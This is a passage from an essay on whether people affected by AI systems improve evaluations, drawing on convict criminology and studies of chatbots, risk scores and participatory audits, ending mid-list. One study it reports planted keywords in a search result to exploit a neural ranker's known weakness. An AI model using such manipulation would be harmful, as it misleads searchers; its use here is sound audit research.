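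But this arrangement excludes nearly everyone who has been imprisoned. According to Newbold and colleagues' figures, the United States held about 2.2 million people when Irwin died in 2010. Even if all 80 registered members of the convict criminology division had been to prison, there would be only one for every 27,500 people held. Some ex-prisoner academics never join the division, but even 800 would be very few by comparison.

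Those few are not a random selection either. According to Earle and colleagues, more than 70 per cent of the women who entered prison in the UK in 2016 had sentences of six months or less, which leaves little time to start a course. Antojado and colleagues describe how those who do get a degree then face police checks by universities and American visa rules that keep them away from conferences.

Newbold and Ross nevertheless called it dangerous that the school had begun to admit people without advanced training. They see prison memoirs as useful source material for academic studies, which leaves most prisoners supplying evidence for others to interpret. Ross later listed three main criticisms of the school: that its methods are not rigorous enough, that it is unnecessarily exclusive, and that it should do more to include women, ethnic minorities and LGBTQ people. As long as every member must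 have both kinds of knowledge, making the school more rigorous tends to conflict with making it less exclusive.

Experience also goes out of date. Newbold, for example, left prison in 1980. Members keep up by visiting prisons and writing to inmates, so they too rely on what other people tell them about current conditions.

### Experience and training in different people

The alternative is for people with different kinds of knowledge to work together. Convict criminology's best-known result came from such a collaboration, in an article Irwin and Cressey published six years before Irwin received his doctorate.

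Jones, of the Kentucky study, had earlier done research while serving a sentence of a year and a day in a maximum-security prison in Minnesota. His colleague Schmid assisted from outside, and Jones returned for further interviews after his release. Jones was already a sociologist, but his being an inmate too raised doubts about his impartiality. Newbold and colleagues say that adding Schmid's perspective controlled the possible imbalance. If so, research training was not enough to ensure impartiality, and a second person provided some of the protection against bias that the founders expected from a doctorate.

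Other partnerships include people with no academic post. Antojado and colleagues note that in 2021 two academics who had never been in prison and a former prisoner who was not an academic published under one shared name to show that they had worked as equals. However, readers cannot tell from a shared name who made the decisions. Antojado and colleagues also mention a book on co-production in criminal justice, meaning research and services that professionals create jointly with the people concerned. None of the book's authors had lived experience.

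In a partnership, the former prisoner can easily end up telling stories while the academic decides what they mean. If Scott is right that every account of experience already contains an interpretation, the academic cannot collect the raw experience without the interpretation. The partners have to argue about the interpretation, as Irwin and Cressey did. There seems to be no direct evidence that partnerships produce better research than former prisoners with doctorates do. The main argument for partnerships is that far more people can take part.

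### Which arrangement AI evaluation could adopt

AI evaluation could use both arrangements, but it could rely only on partnership. Someone whose family was flagged by a screening tool might become a statistician, and she would be valuable to an evaluation team. But a doctorate takes years and developers often replace their models within months, so the tool might no longer exist by the time she qualified. Irwin's memories of prison in the 1950s, by contrast, were still relevant when he published in 1962.

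Partnership also suits what decision subjects know. A parent in Allegheny County cannot see how the screening tool reached its score, but she may know that a former partner made repeated false reports about her. An analyst with access to the records would see several reports and might have no reason to doubt them. Together they could check across thousands of cases whether repeated calls from one person raise a family's score. The parent would not need a doctorate for this, though she would need someone to explain what the score is for and what the records can show. If the cases did not show this pattern, she could be mistaken about how the tool works even though the reports in her own file were false.

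## Moving the argument from prisons to AI evaluation

A parent who suspects that a former partner's false reports raised her family's score can help an analyst only if she knows something the analyst doesn't, somebody asks her, and the two of them have a way to check it. Convict criminologists could take some of this for granted, since nobody doubts that a prisoner has experienced prison, but anyone applying their argument to AI has to defend each condition.

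### The argument in five premises

Neither the criminologists nor the AI researchers set out the transferred argument in full. It could run as follows:

1. Evaluators choose what to measure from what they know about a system's effects.
2. Affected people know some of those effects before evaluators do, or know them better.
3. Affected people are mostly absent from evaluation.
4. Evaluators can put affected people's knowledge into a usable form, such as a test case, a measure or a hypothesis.
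5. Affected people can observe enough of the system to have such knowledge.

If all of this is true, involving affected people would make evaluations more valid. This parallels the middle claim about prison, that former prisoners notice errors outsiders miss. It does not follow that affected people should run evaluations, or that their view should prevail when the data contradict it.

The argument is also separate from the moral case for participation. Megan Price directs the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a nonprofit that applies statistics to human rights violations. She writes in HRDAG's *The Data are Clear* that many scientists and AI developers think involving affected communities is probably the right thing to do but fear that it will make the science worse. The five premises are meant to answer that fear.

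The fifth premise is worth stating separately because prisons and AI systems differ most on it, even though it may look redundant, since people can hardly know what they cannot observe.

### Users who noticed first

Evaluators who rely on their own idea of what matters can miss a lot. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) describes an AI research assistant that tailors its reports to each user. The researchers first evaluated it without users, then interviewed users, who raised problems the earlier tests had missed. To check whether AI judges could have caught those problems, the researchers had four language models predict which outputs users had disliked. There were two liked outputs for every disliked one, so always answering "liked" would have been right two-thirds of the time. None of the four models beat that kind of guessing, though the researchers acknowledge that a heavily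 engineered judge might do better.

Software faults provide clearer evidence that users can know an effect first. In March 2026, people who program with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, began to complain that it had got worse. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, neither the company's own use of the tool nor its evaluations reproduced the problems at first. It eventually traced them to three changes:

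- On 4 March it had lowered the default amount of reasoning that the model did.
- On 26 March it introduced a bug that affected any session left idle for more than an hour. From then on, the software deleted the model's earlier reasoning at every turn, which made the model seem forgetful.
- On 16 April it instructed the model to keep its answers short, which made its programming worse. Weeks of internal testing had found no such effect, but a broader set of tests, run during the investigation, included one that showed a 3% drop.

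Something similar had happened the year before. Anthropic admitted that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Users of Claude Code noticed that the tool had become forgetful but did not know why. Irwin was in a similar position when he first read the sociologists. Even engineers with access to the code took more than a week to find the bug responsible, and Anthropic credits the users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples with making the repairs possible.

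These were customers, whose complaints a company has commercial reasons to take seriously. In an essay for the Social Science Research Council, however, the founder of Measure, an organisation that works on community-led evaluation, writes that across education, healthcare, public safety and AI, the communities most affected are often the first to recognise a problem and the last to be believed. The founder is drawing on a decade of practice rather than a count of cases, and could easily have forgotten false alarms.

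Some affected people do take part in work on AI systems, but usually not when it would make the most difference. *AI From the Margins (AIM)* (2026) notes that participation typically starts after other people have defined the problem and the criteria for success. *Co-research in the development of AI and digital health tools*, a systematic review of work on cancer care, found a lack of stakeholder involvement in choosing training data and validating models. Most of the studies it covers evaluated whether people found a tool usable and acceptable. A patient in such a study can report that the screen is confusing, but has no say in how to decide whether the predictions are good enough.

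### Prisoners can compare notes

The sociologist Erving Goffman counted prisons among what he called "total institutions", where people in a similar position, cut off from the wider community, sleep, work and spend their free time under a single authority. Prisoners are well placed to study such an institution because they are there day and night for months or years, and so see unusual events as well as the routine. They can also ask the people around them, who live under much the same rules, whether they have had the same experiences.

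Glenn Rodríguez, an inmate in upstate New York, used these advantages to investigate an algorithm. He had a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation, but in 2016 the parole board denied him parole because of a high score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The New York Times' *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017) reports that he found an error in one of the answers on his assessment. But the company that sells COMPAS treats the weight of each answer as a trade secret, so he could not prove how much the error mattered.

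Rodríguez did get a rough idea by comparing his results with those of other prisoners. The Society Pages, a sociology site, reproduces the account he gave to the writer Rebecca Wexler. He had been in prison long enough to know men with similar backgrounds who were willing to show him their results. One man's answers matched his except on question 19, which asks the evaluator whether the prisoner appears to have "notable disciplinary issues". Then another inmate was reassessed, and only that answer changed, from yes to no. That inmate's score fell from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale.

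An auditor with full access would do much the same thing, changing one input while holding the others fixed and looking at the score. Two comparisons cannot establish how COMPAS works in general, because the effect of one answer may depend on the others. But they gave Rodríguez a precise hypothesis that anyone able to run the program could easily have checked. Nobody corrected his score, though he won parole in 2017 despite it.

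Living in a prison does not by itself teach someone how prisoners are scored. Under a Louisiana law that ProPublica investigated, only prisoners whom a scoring system called TIGER rates as low risk can apply for parole. Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old, learned two months before his hearing that his moderate rating had made him ineligible. He told reporters that prisoners have no idea how the scores work. TIGER relies mostly on facts a prisoner cannot change, such as age at first arrest and earlier parole violations, so he cannot learn about the system by behaving differently and watching his score. Rodríguez learned about his scoring system because he saw other men's answers beside their scores, and because one of those answers changed.

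### Separate, personalised and changing outputs

A chatbot user usually sees only her own conversations, and other people's may look different. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, recruited 400 users of ChatGPT and 400 of Gemini, who pasted the same 13 prompts into their own accounts. The researchers compared the answers with those the same models gave when queried directly, with no memory of any user. Asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla 93% of the time when queried directly and 35% of the time in users' accounts. On one multiple-choice medical question, the users between them received all four possible answers.

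The researchers had deliberately picked benchmark questions whose answers already varied, and the models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now old. Some of the difference may also come from how the companies set up their apps rather than from each user's history. But any system that adapts to its users creates the same difficulty. Unlike Rodríguez, who could ask around, a woman who gets a bad answer can't tell whether everyone gets it, only people like her, or only her.

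The outputs also change over time. Anthropic changed Claude Code in three ways within about six weeks, and each change affected a different share of users on a different schedule. Together, the complaints looked like a broad but inconsistent decline, and at first the company struggled to distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. Two users who compared notes might have wrongly concluded that one of them was imagining the problem, because only one had encountered the bug.

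Personalisation therefore makes a user's testimony harder to replace but also less informative about anyone else. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (Cha, 2026) emphasises the first point. Cha argues that many audits assume that auditors can specify a harm without observing real use, that members of a demographic group experience it alike, and that it stays the same over time. Personalised systems make all three assumptions less reliable. For example, someone may welcome a chatbot's suggestions of food from her own culture but later see them as stereotyping. An auditor who tested any single suggestion might find nothing wrong.

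This position paper offers arguments but no new measurements. Cha limits the argument to "experiential harms", which users can identify for themselves and report feeling bad about. Users are the best available witnesses to these harms because they can hardly be mistaken that a reply upset them, though they may be wrong about why the system produced it. The definition also leaves out people who don't notice that a system has harmed them.

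Cha argues that a system that learned what each user finds harmful would put most of the work on people whose views are furthest from its defaults, because they would have to correct it more often and disclose more about themselves. Cha would prefer to let users flag a harmful reply when it occurs, and to show them other users' descriptions, which they could adopt, amend or reject. Prisoners can compare experiences because they live together, and Cha's approach would give chatbot users some of the same opportunity.

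Evaluators could also simulate users. When Wang and colleagues gave the model a short profile of a supposed user, its answers tended to vary even more than those in real accounts. Simulation may therefore be an easy way to discover the range of a system's behavior. It is less likely to show which behaviors matter to people, because the AI judges were bad at predicting what users of the research assistant would dislike.

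### People who do not know about the system

Decision subjects are often in a weaker position than users, because they may not know that a system played any part. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) reports that awareness of different uses of AI varied widely in a UK survey of 3,513 people. Some 93% had heard of driverless cars. Say's *Survey shows concerns in public attitudes towards AI* (2025) reports that only 18% knew about the use of AI for welfare benefits. Benefit claimants may know more than the general public, but many of them are probably unaware of it too.

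Somebody who does not know that a system scored her cannot blame or credit it for the decision, but she may know a lot about the effects, such as a payment that stopped, an investigator at the door, or a form that recorded her answer wrongly. An evaluator who knows where the system operates can connect these effects to it. The premise that affected people can observe enough of the system is therefore stricter than necessary. They only need to observe some of its effects, provided somebody can trace those effects back to the system.

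This fixes the argument but adds a requirement. Irwin needed only his memory and a library to see that the sociologists had missed something, whereas a benefit claimant also needs someone who knows about the system to find her.

### Equipoise, measurement, explanation, inference and interpretation

Even accurate knowledge of an effect does not automatically improve an evaluation. *How public involvement can improve the science of AI* (Matias and Price, 2025) explains in detail how it could. Price and J. Nathan Matias, who founded the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell, name five stages at which the public can help.

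Matias and Price start from equipoise. In medicine, the word means real uncertainty about which treatment is better, which justifies a trial. They use it for a situation in which people who disagree, or are unsure what to do, commit to a shared process and accept the outcome. For instance, a county and the parents it investigates might agree in advance on what pattern in the records would show that repeated false reports raise scores. Neither side could then easily dismiss the test because it disliked the result. Equipoise discourages people from choosing a measure after they have seen the data, though it doesn't make the measure more accurate.

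Participation can improve measurement more directly. HRDAG's *New Research Shows Community Engagement Improves the Validity and Reliability* gives the example of AI meant to improve patients' health. Healthcare costs are easy to track, so an evaluator may use them as a stand-in for health. But costs also fall when patients stop going to the doctor or miss an important screening test. Patients and nurses could point this out before the evaluator reported a success.

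Price's favourite example concerns complaints against Chicago police officers. For years the department published only its own summaries of them. After a lawsuit by the Invisible Institute, a journalism organisation, a judge ordered the release of the full texts in 2020. According to HRDAG, hundreds of volunteers met in reading groups and sorted complaints into categories. Data scientists then trained a machine-learning model on the volunteers' categories and used it to sort the rest. The volunteers had classed as sexual assault or rape some incidents that the police summaries described as more routine, such as an inappropriate search. They also noticed how often people complained that the police had not responded to a missing-person report, which led to an investigation that won a Pulitzer Prize.

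That is good evidence that the choice of categories matters. However, the volunteers were using AI to evaluate the police, not evaluating an AI system, and HRDAG does not say how many of them had filed a complaint themselves. Careful readers from any background might have spotted the discrepancy once they had the full texts.

Explanation concerns why a system behaves as it does. Rodríguez's discovery about question 19 is a good example, although he made it without researchers. He noticed that his score seemed wrong and found an input that could account for it.

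In the inference stage, evaluators draw conclusions from the data. HRDAG's example is its reanalysis, with the American Civil Liberties Union, of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. According to a summary of *How public involvement can improve the science of AI*, the original evaluation relied on a statistic called AUC, which is roughly the chance that the tool scores a randomly chosen family it should flag above a randomly chosen family it should not. A tool can have a high overall AUC and still tend to rank Black families who need no attention above white families who do. The reanalysis found a ranking bias against Black families that the overall AUC did not show.

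A statistician could have found that bias without speaking to a single parent. HRDAG says the project taught it the value of involving the public, but does not explain in its announcement what families contributed. Their suspicions may have prompted someone to look for the bias. The same summary includes a more straightforward way for participants to help researchers avoid a wrong conclusion. When researchers debrief them, participants may reveal that a platform changed partway through the study. Researchers who missed the change could attribute its effects to whatever they were testing.

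Interpretation is deciding what a finding means. Suppose an evaluation shows that families hardly ever challenge their scores. County officials might conclude that families are satisfied, while a parent might explain that nobody told her there was a score. Both explanations are hypotheses, and the county can test hers by asking other families whether they knew about their scores.

Matias and Price took these cases largely from their own work and chose ones in which participation helped. The cases make it plausible that public involvement can improve an evaluation at several points, but Price's verdict that "the data are clear" claims more than these cases show. To find out how often participation helps, researchers would have to compare evaluations that involved the public with similar ones that did not, and count the times when participation added only delay and expense.

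### From interviews to rating items

Turning a remark in an interview into something an evaluator can score takes several steps, which Wang, Epps and colleagues describe in detail in *AI for Abolition?*. They worked with practitioners of restorative and transformative justice, who bring together people who have caused harm and people who have suffered it, and try to repair the damage without relying on punishment. They wanted to find out which language models, if any, could support this work. One of the four researchers has been personally affected by the criminal justice system, so the project is at least loosely related to convict criminology.

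The researchers interviewed nine practitioners across the United States with nearly 100 years of combined experience. They then held a group session with six of them and presented their findings, so the practitioners could correct any misunderstandings. After a short introduction to AI, the practitioners split into three groups. Each group imagined mediating a particular conflict and discussed how technology might help.

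The researchers derived six principles from the interviews and turned them into 12 questions about a model's output. "Violence creates more violence" became two questions: whether the actions the model suggests help the practitioner to practise non-violence, and whether its language is restorative and avoids words such as "punishment", "shame" and "should". "We can't spread what we don't practise" became four, including whether the output encourages practitioners to notice their own bias and to respect their own limits. Annotators will rate each output on a five-point scale for every question and highlight the passages that justify the rating. They will also see pairs of answers to the same prompt and choose the better one.

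A benchmark designer who had never met these practitioners would probably not have thought to test whether a model reminds a mediator of her own limits. The project therefore supports the premise that evaluators can make such knowledge usable, but each step can lose or distort it. A model could avoid every discouraged word and still suggest something coercive, which is presumably why there is a separate question about actions. One of the 12 questions rewards a model for describing the shortcomings of existing institutions. A model that criticised the police in every answer might score well on that question, even when someone urgently needed them.

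This isn't necessarily a flaw, because the researchers set out to measure how well a model fits the practitioners' values. But a high score doesn't show that a model helps the people in the conflict. The practitioners would be the users, and they wanted help with agendas, record-keeping and reflection after a session. The researchers did not interview the people whose conflicts the practitioners mediate, although a transcript of what those people said might end up in the system.

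When the paper appeared in 2025, the researchers had not yet tested the models. They planned to run each prompt ten times on models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and to compare the annotators' ratings with those of experts in the field. Close agreement would show that the annotators apply the questions as the experts do, but not that the questions are the right ones.

### How many testers it takes to meet a fault

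A calculation with invented numbers shows when it helps to recruit affected people as testers. Suppose a chatbot has a fault that affects only people who write in a certain dialect. They make up 1 in 40 users, and each of them has a 1 in 5 chance of meeting the fault during a test session. A randomly chosen user then has a 1 in 200 chance of meeting it (1/5 × 1/40).

If each tester meets the fault with probability *p*, she misses it with probability 1 − *p*. If the testers are independent of one another, all *n* of them miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one of them meets it is therefore

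1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With 30 randomly chosen testers, *p* is 1/200 and the chance is 14%. With 30 testers who write in the dialect, *p* is 1/5 and the chance is 99.9%. An evaluator would need 598 randomly chosen testers to reach 95%, but 14 who write in the dialect.

Recruiting affected people helps less if they don't recognise the faults they meet. A tester might receive a worse answer because of her dialect and assume that every user gets answers like that. If only a tenth of the dialect writers who meet the fault recognise it, *p* falls from 1/5 to 1/50, and the chance that at least one of the 30 reports it drops to 45%. That is still about three times the random panel's 14%, which assumes that every random tester who meets the fault recognises it. But the panel of dialect writers would miss the fault more often than not.

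The calculation also assumes that the evaluator knew which group to recruit. Thirty speakers of a different dialect could not find this fault. One report may also not be enough, since the company has to distinguish it from ordinary complaints, which Anthropic found difficult. Testers who can compare their results are more likely to recognise a fault, because a difference between two people's answers is easier to see than a defect in one answer.

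### What no applicant can see

Some effects of a system are invisible to everyone affected, however alert they are. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a system screens job applications and rejects 60% of applicants from one group and 50% from another. Each applicant sees only one decision, so none of them can observe the ten-point gap. A rejected applicant from the first group can't tell whether she would have succeeded as a member of the second, since half of that group are rejected too.

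An analyst can find it by comparing records, if there are enough of them. By the usual conventions, a test should have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of raising a false alarm when there is none. These two requirements correspond to the values 0.84 and 1.96 on the normal curve. The number of records needed from each group is approximately

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)²,

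which comes to about 385. The two products in the middle measure how much the decisions vary within each group, and the gap appears squared at the end, so a gap half as large would take roughly four times as many records.

If thirty applicants from each group met and pooled their results, they would have far too few to detect the gap reliably. On average, 18 of the first thirty and 15 of the second would have received a rejection, a difference that chance could easily produce or reverse. The same statistical test would detect the gap only about 12% of the time. A panel of thirty people can be excellent at finding a fault that affects one in five of them and still be nearly useless for finding a moderate difference in rates.

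Even with 385 records from each group, the analyst would show only that the rates differ. The difference might be due to qualifications, or to the system penalising something unrelated to the job. Applicants may be able to help explain it. One who took two years off to care for a relative could suggest that the system marks down gaps in employment, and the analyst could then compare applicants with and without such gaps.

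## What affected people have found when they tested AI systems

A rejected applicant may be able to suggest why a hiring system turned her down, but that is a reason to involve applicants only if their suggestions are better than other people's. Researchers could test this by giving affected people and others the same task, but they seldom do. Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2025) did so in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*. They asked disabled and non-disabled people to rate the same comments, and compared both groups with AI systems.

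### Disabled and non-disabled raters

Online platforms use AI to find abusive comments, and Phutane and colleagues tested how well it recognises ableism, or prejudice against disabled people. They gathered 200 comments, mostly from social media, and classed 175 as ableist. The other 25 had nothing to do with disability or described someone's own experience of it. They recruited 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled people through the survey site Prolific, and each person rated up to ten comments for toxicity and ableism on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers also ran the comments through four large language models and three toxicity classifiers, programs that score text for abuse.

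According to the paper's text, the classifiers gave ableist comments an average toxicity score of 2.46, while disabled people gave them 7.07. Its results table lists higher averages for the classifiers, with 3.34 for Google's, 3.39 for Microsoft's and 4.03 for OpenAI's. On either set of figures, the classifiers rated these comments much less toxic than disabled people did.

But non-disabled people averaged 6.01. By the table's figures, that is only 1.1 points below the disabled raters' average, while the classifiers were about 3.5 points below it. If the two groups were otherwise alike, disability explains about 30% of the gap between the classifiers and the disabled raters, or 23% if the figure of 2.46 is right. Sixty non-disabled people would have been enough to show that the classifiers were bad at this.

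The remaining difference was that disabled raters were harsher only about the comments that the researchers had classed as ableist. On the 25 non-ableist comments, disabled people averaged 2.55 and non-disabled people 2.44, which is too close to distinguish statistically. This pattern does not fit the worry of convict criminology's critics that people with a grievance will see wrongdoing everywhere.

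Three of the language models came closer to disabled people's average rating than non-disabled people did: GPT-4 averaged 6.28, Claude 6.50 and Llama 6.91. But a model can match the average and still misjudge individual comments. One post explained, in capital letters, that a common word for people with dwarfism is a slur. Disabled people rated it 1.33 for ableism, while Claude gave it 6.6 and Llama 6.0, so a filter that relied on either model might have removed a complaint about abuse. GPT-4 made the opposite mistake with a comment that called autism a gift because it "makes you smart", rating it 3.80 for toxicity when disabled people rated it 9.67.

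Developers have since replaced these models with much more capable ones, which may not make the same errors, but the difference between the two groups of people does not depend on the models.

The results are somewhat circular, because the researchers collected ableist comments by searching for posts in which disabled people had objected to them, then found that disabled people rated these comments as more toxic than others did. There is no evidence outside the ratings that 7.07 is correct and 6.01 is too low. Their definition of toxicity resembled Google's, which refers to comments likely to make people leave a discussion, so researchers could in principle check the ratings by observing who leaves. The scores for single comments are also rough, since each comment had on average at most six or seven disabled raters and three non-disabled ones.

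The participants' written explanations are better evidence of what disabled people know. One comment claimed that a blind person cannot have light-sensitive migraines. Claude objected, rather vaguely, that this treated disabilities as mutually exclusive. A disabled participant pointed out that many legally blind people have some sight. An evaluator can check that fact and turn it into a test case, although an eye doctor could also have supplied it. In a follow-up, 40 more disabled people found many of the models' explanations generic or condescending. Non-disabled people might have felt the same, but none took part.

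### Two readings of the same complaints

In the Chicago project that HRDAG describes, volunteers and police classified the same complaints, and the volunteers recognised allegations of rape that the police summaries had played down. This is better evidence than people's impressions of a system, because anyone who doubts the volunteers can reread the complaints. The volunteers may have known more about how people experience police misconduct, but they also did not work for the police, and that independence alone could explain the result. The project could have tested this by giving a sample of the complaints to readers in another city who had no dealings with the Chicago police and no reason to protect them. If those readers had also recognised the allegations of rape, independence would have been enough without experience, at least for that category of complaint.

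HRDAG, whose data scientist helped with the analysis, does not say how many complaints the volunteers and the police classified differently, or how often the volunteers disagreed with one another. This matters because the machine-learning model that sorted the remaining complaints was trained on the volunteers' classifications. If the volunteers consistently misread one kind of complaint, the model would probably have repeated the mistake in complaints that none of them had read.

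The reanalysis of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool is weaker evidence for the value of experience, because the announcement of the research lists no particular finding as coming from affected families. A dated record of who proposed each test would help. If parents had said beforehand that the tool ranked families like theirs too high, the reanalysis would resemble Irwin's work on the inmate code, where data partly confirmed a former prisoner's suspicion. Without such a record, credit for the findings belongs to the statisticians.

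### Teachers in Hawai'i

*Whose Knowledge Counts?* describes four one-hour workshops held in March 2025 with 22 public elementary school teachers on O'ahu. The researchers showed the teachers material from ChatGPT and Gemini: a maths puzzle about picking pineapples, a conversation with a simulated Captain Cook, and pictures of a Hawaiian classroom and of an *'ohe kāpala*, a bamboo stamp for decorating cloth.

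Between them, the teachers complained of factual errors, superficial references to Hawai'i, history told from a Western point of view, a lack of diversity, and a tendency to treat Hawaiian culture as a thing of the past. An outsider could easily have missed some of these problems. One teacher who used ChatGPT to organise traditional stories over the school year noticed that it had confused two different stories about Maui. Others remarked that all the children in the classroom picture looked Polynesian, though many of their own pupils are white. An evaluator who knew only that AI tends to leave out Indigenous people might have thought that picture was an improvement.

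Most teachers found the pineapple puzzle offensive because of the part plantations played in the colonisation of Hawai'i, but some saw no bias in it. In one workshop, the teachers had never heard of an *'ohe kāpala*, so they could hardly tell that the picture misrepresented it. In another, a Native Hawaiian teacher said that many new teachers from the mainland would use such material "without thinking twice". Working in a Hawaiian school was therefore not enough to catch the error in the picture. Teachers also needed to know about Hawaiian crafts, and a museum curator elsewhere may know more about these than a local teacher.

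The workshops are better evidence that teachers can recognise problems in AI output than that they can discover them. The researchers already knew what was wrong with the puzzle and the Cook conversation, and they opened each session with a presentation that covered bias in AI. The confused stories about Maui are stronger evidence of discovery, because the teacher had found that mistake at work, without help.

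The researchers did not give the same material to outsiders. One teacher guessed that "somebody in Kansas" might accept the classroom picture as realistic, and a few workshops there could have tested this.

### Technical training and experience together

In Pranav, Valentine and colleagues (2026), in *Queering the Audits*, the participants came closer to being convict criminologists. They were 16 queer people attending an AI conference, and most had worked on language or image systems or on AI policy. They split into four groups, each with a different case:

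- a therapy chatbot for queer youth
- a free chatbot that chooses advertisements according to what users confide in it
- a system that removes sexually explicit images from social media
- the work of labelling hateful material so that AI can learn to detect it

Each group spent 30 minutes filling in a worksheet that asked about four types of harm at each stage of a system's development. All four groups traced harms to early decisions about what problem to solve and what data to collect. The group on image removal, for example, asked whose norms determined what counts as "sexually explicit". This question is useful to evaluators because a system can follow its definition accurately and still remove harmless pictures of drag performers. The group on therapy chatbots also found that the benefit of access might outweigh the harms for a young person who cannot safely see a therapist.

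However, the groups worked from descriptions of imaginary systems, so they could not have observed a fault in one. The worksheet asked them who had decided that the problem needed solving and whose data the system included, so it is unsurprising that they found harms in those areas. Pranav and colleagues acknowledge that the shared worksheet may have produced the agreement between groups. They also say they cannot show that the workshop found anything a technical audit would have missed, because they had no non-participatory audit of the same systems for comparison.

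Even a comparison with ordinary technical auditors would have left some questions open. Nearly everyone in the workshop had both technical training and experience of being queer, so nobody can tell which of the two led to a given finding. The same problem arises with convict criminologists who have doctorates.

### The planted search result

Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026), in *All Eyes on the Ranker*, gave people a working search engine to examine and hid a fault in it. They built the search engine on a copy of Wikipedia and recruited 21 participants at the University of Glasgow, many of them students, for three workshops of two and a half hours each.

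The participants began by searching for "famous doctor". A simple program that matches keywords returned mostly irrelevant pages. Then a neural model, which takes account of meaning, reordered the results and put biographies at the top. On a standard measure of ranking quality from 0 to 1, the keyword program scored 0.09 and the neural model scored 1. The participants also preferred the neural model, but they noticed that the doctors in its results were mostly dead men, and largely European. The score did not reflect this because it measured only the relevance of the results.

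The participants also named many other harms, including misinformation, political polarisation and the concentration of power in a few companies. They wanted to see where the articles came from and to be able to report bad results. Rezk and colleagues treat this range as a strength of participatory auditing, but it is less impressive than it looks, because the participants were applying what they already believed about search engines to a system that gave them little evidence of it. Those beliefs may well be true, but nobody can observe political polarisation in ten Wikipedia results. The participants also had some idea what to look for, because before anyone used the search engine, the workshop had included a search for "chemist" whose results also lacked women and ethnic minorities.

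The last task was a search for "Tylenol", an American brand of painkiller. The biography of a woman called Helen Keaney normally ranked 17th, but the researchers had inserted the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" into its title and summary. This exploited a known weakness of the neural model and moved the biography into the top five. The researchers displayed only five results, partly to make the manipulated one easier to spot.

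The participants nevertheless accepted the list at first, and one described the results as "quite relevant". They began to doubt the biography only after the facilitators asked them several times to look more closely, and even then they were unsure what had happened. In one note they suggested that the AI had made the entry up, and in another that Keaney had arranged it as a publicity stunt.

Rezk and colleagues think the neural model's earlier success had made the participants trust it. That is plausible, but everyone did the tasks in the same order, so the participants might have missed the biography just as easily at the start, or been tired by the end. Some may also have known little about Tylenol, which British pharmacies do not normally sell. No experts attempted the task, so nobody knows whether experts would have done better. A search engineer who had read about the weakness would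 probably have recognised the inserted words if she had stopped to read them.

The participants saw the fault and did not recognise it, much like the dialect writers in the earlier calculation who assumed that everyone got bad answers. They were ordinary users, and nothing in daily life teaches people that a ranking model responds to the word "relevant". But it takes no technical knowledge to see that a stranger's biography is out of place in a list of results about a painkiller. The participants also had every reason to be alert, because the researchers had told them they were conducting an audit. People searching at home would presumably notice even less.

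### When professionals judge the answers

This might be a reason to leave the testing to professionals. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot answers to invented messages about problems such as depression, psychosis and eating disorders. The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together going through the rating scales and practising, then each rated every answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including correctness, empathy and the severity of potential harm.

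The raters' agreement was poor. The researchers measured it with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the answers rather than between the raters. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and a value below 0.40 conventionally counts as poor. The values for the eight qualities ranged from 0.087 to 0.295.

The psychiatrists agreed least about "boundaries", meaning how clearly the chatbot conveyed its limits. One of them gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, and explained that an answer earned a high mark only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the chatbot suggested professional help and did not claim to offer therapy. This more lenient psychiatrist gave 170 answers a 4, and the stricter one gave 163 of those a 2. Both applied their standards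 consistently. Averaging their scores for those 163 answers would give a 3, which neither of them thought was right.

Jafari and colleagues emphasise that the psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where mistakes are most dangerous. But their table shows marginally more disagreement about answers that might reinforce hallucinations, and disagreement varied little between topics. The average deviation between raters was 0.60 of a point for answers about suicidal thoughts and 0.46 for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Three psychiatrists are also a very small sample of the profession. According to Stanford's *Study exposes major flaw in AI mental health safety testing*, the researchers later polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a conference, who were also divided almost evenly, but the article gives no figures for the split.

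The researchers did not ask any patients to rate the answers, so the study gives no reason to think that patients would judge them better. It does show that an evaluator cannot use psychiatrists' average scores as an answer key for marking patients' judgements. Some of the disagreement seems avoidable, because an evaluator can record whether an answer includes a statement that it comes from an AI separately from opinions about whether it should. All three psychiatrists would presumably agree on the factual question.

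*Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (Sim, Lee and Choo, 2025) involved both professionals and people with lived experience. Twelve trained peer supporters, who help others with mental health problems partly by drawing on their own experience, held text conversations with an AI model playing a distressed client. They could see replies that AI suggested. Six mental health professionals then reviewed recordings of the conversations. Both groups thought the system could be useful for training, but the professionals consistently found that the supporters had missed signs of distress and given advice too early.

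This is some evidence that training helps people notice things that experience does not. Peer supporters are also generally expected to avoid prescriptive advice, so the disagreement was not just due to different standards for professionals and volunteers. But the professionals held no conversations of their own for the supporters to review. If they had, the supporters might have found different faults, such as replies that followed good practice but felt cold.

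### How to make a fair comparison

A better test would give affected and unaffected people the same task, as Phutane and colleagues did, and include a planted fault that participants could find or miss, as Rezk and colleagues did. Phutane's task had no right answers, and Rezk's study tested only one kind of participant.

Suppose that a government agency wants to evaluate a chatbot that advises people on disability benefits. Researchers could plant 20 faults in it, such as a wrong deadline or advice that ignores conditions which vary from day to day. They would then ask four kinds of team to find as many as they could:

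- people who have claimed disability benefits but have no training in evaluation
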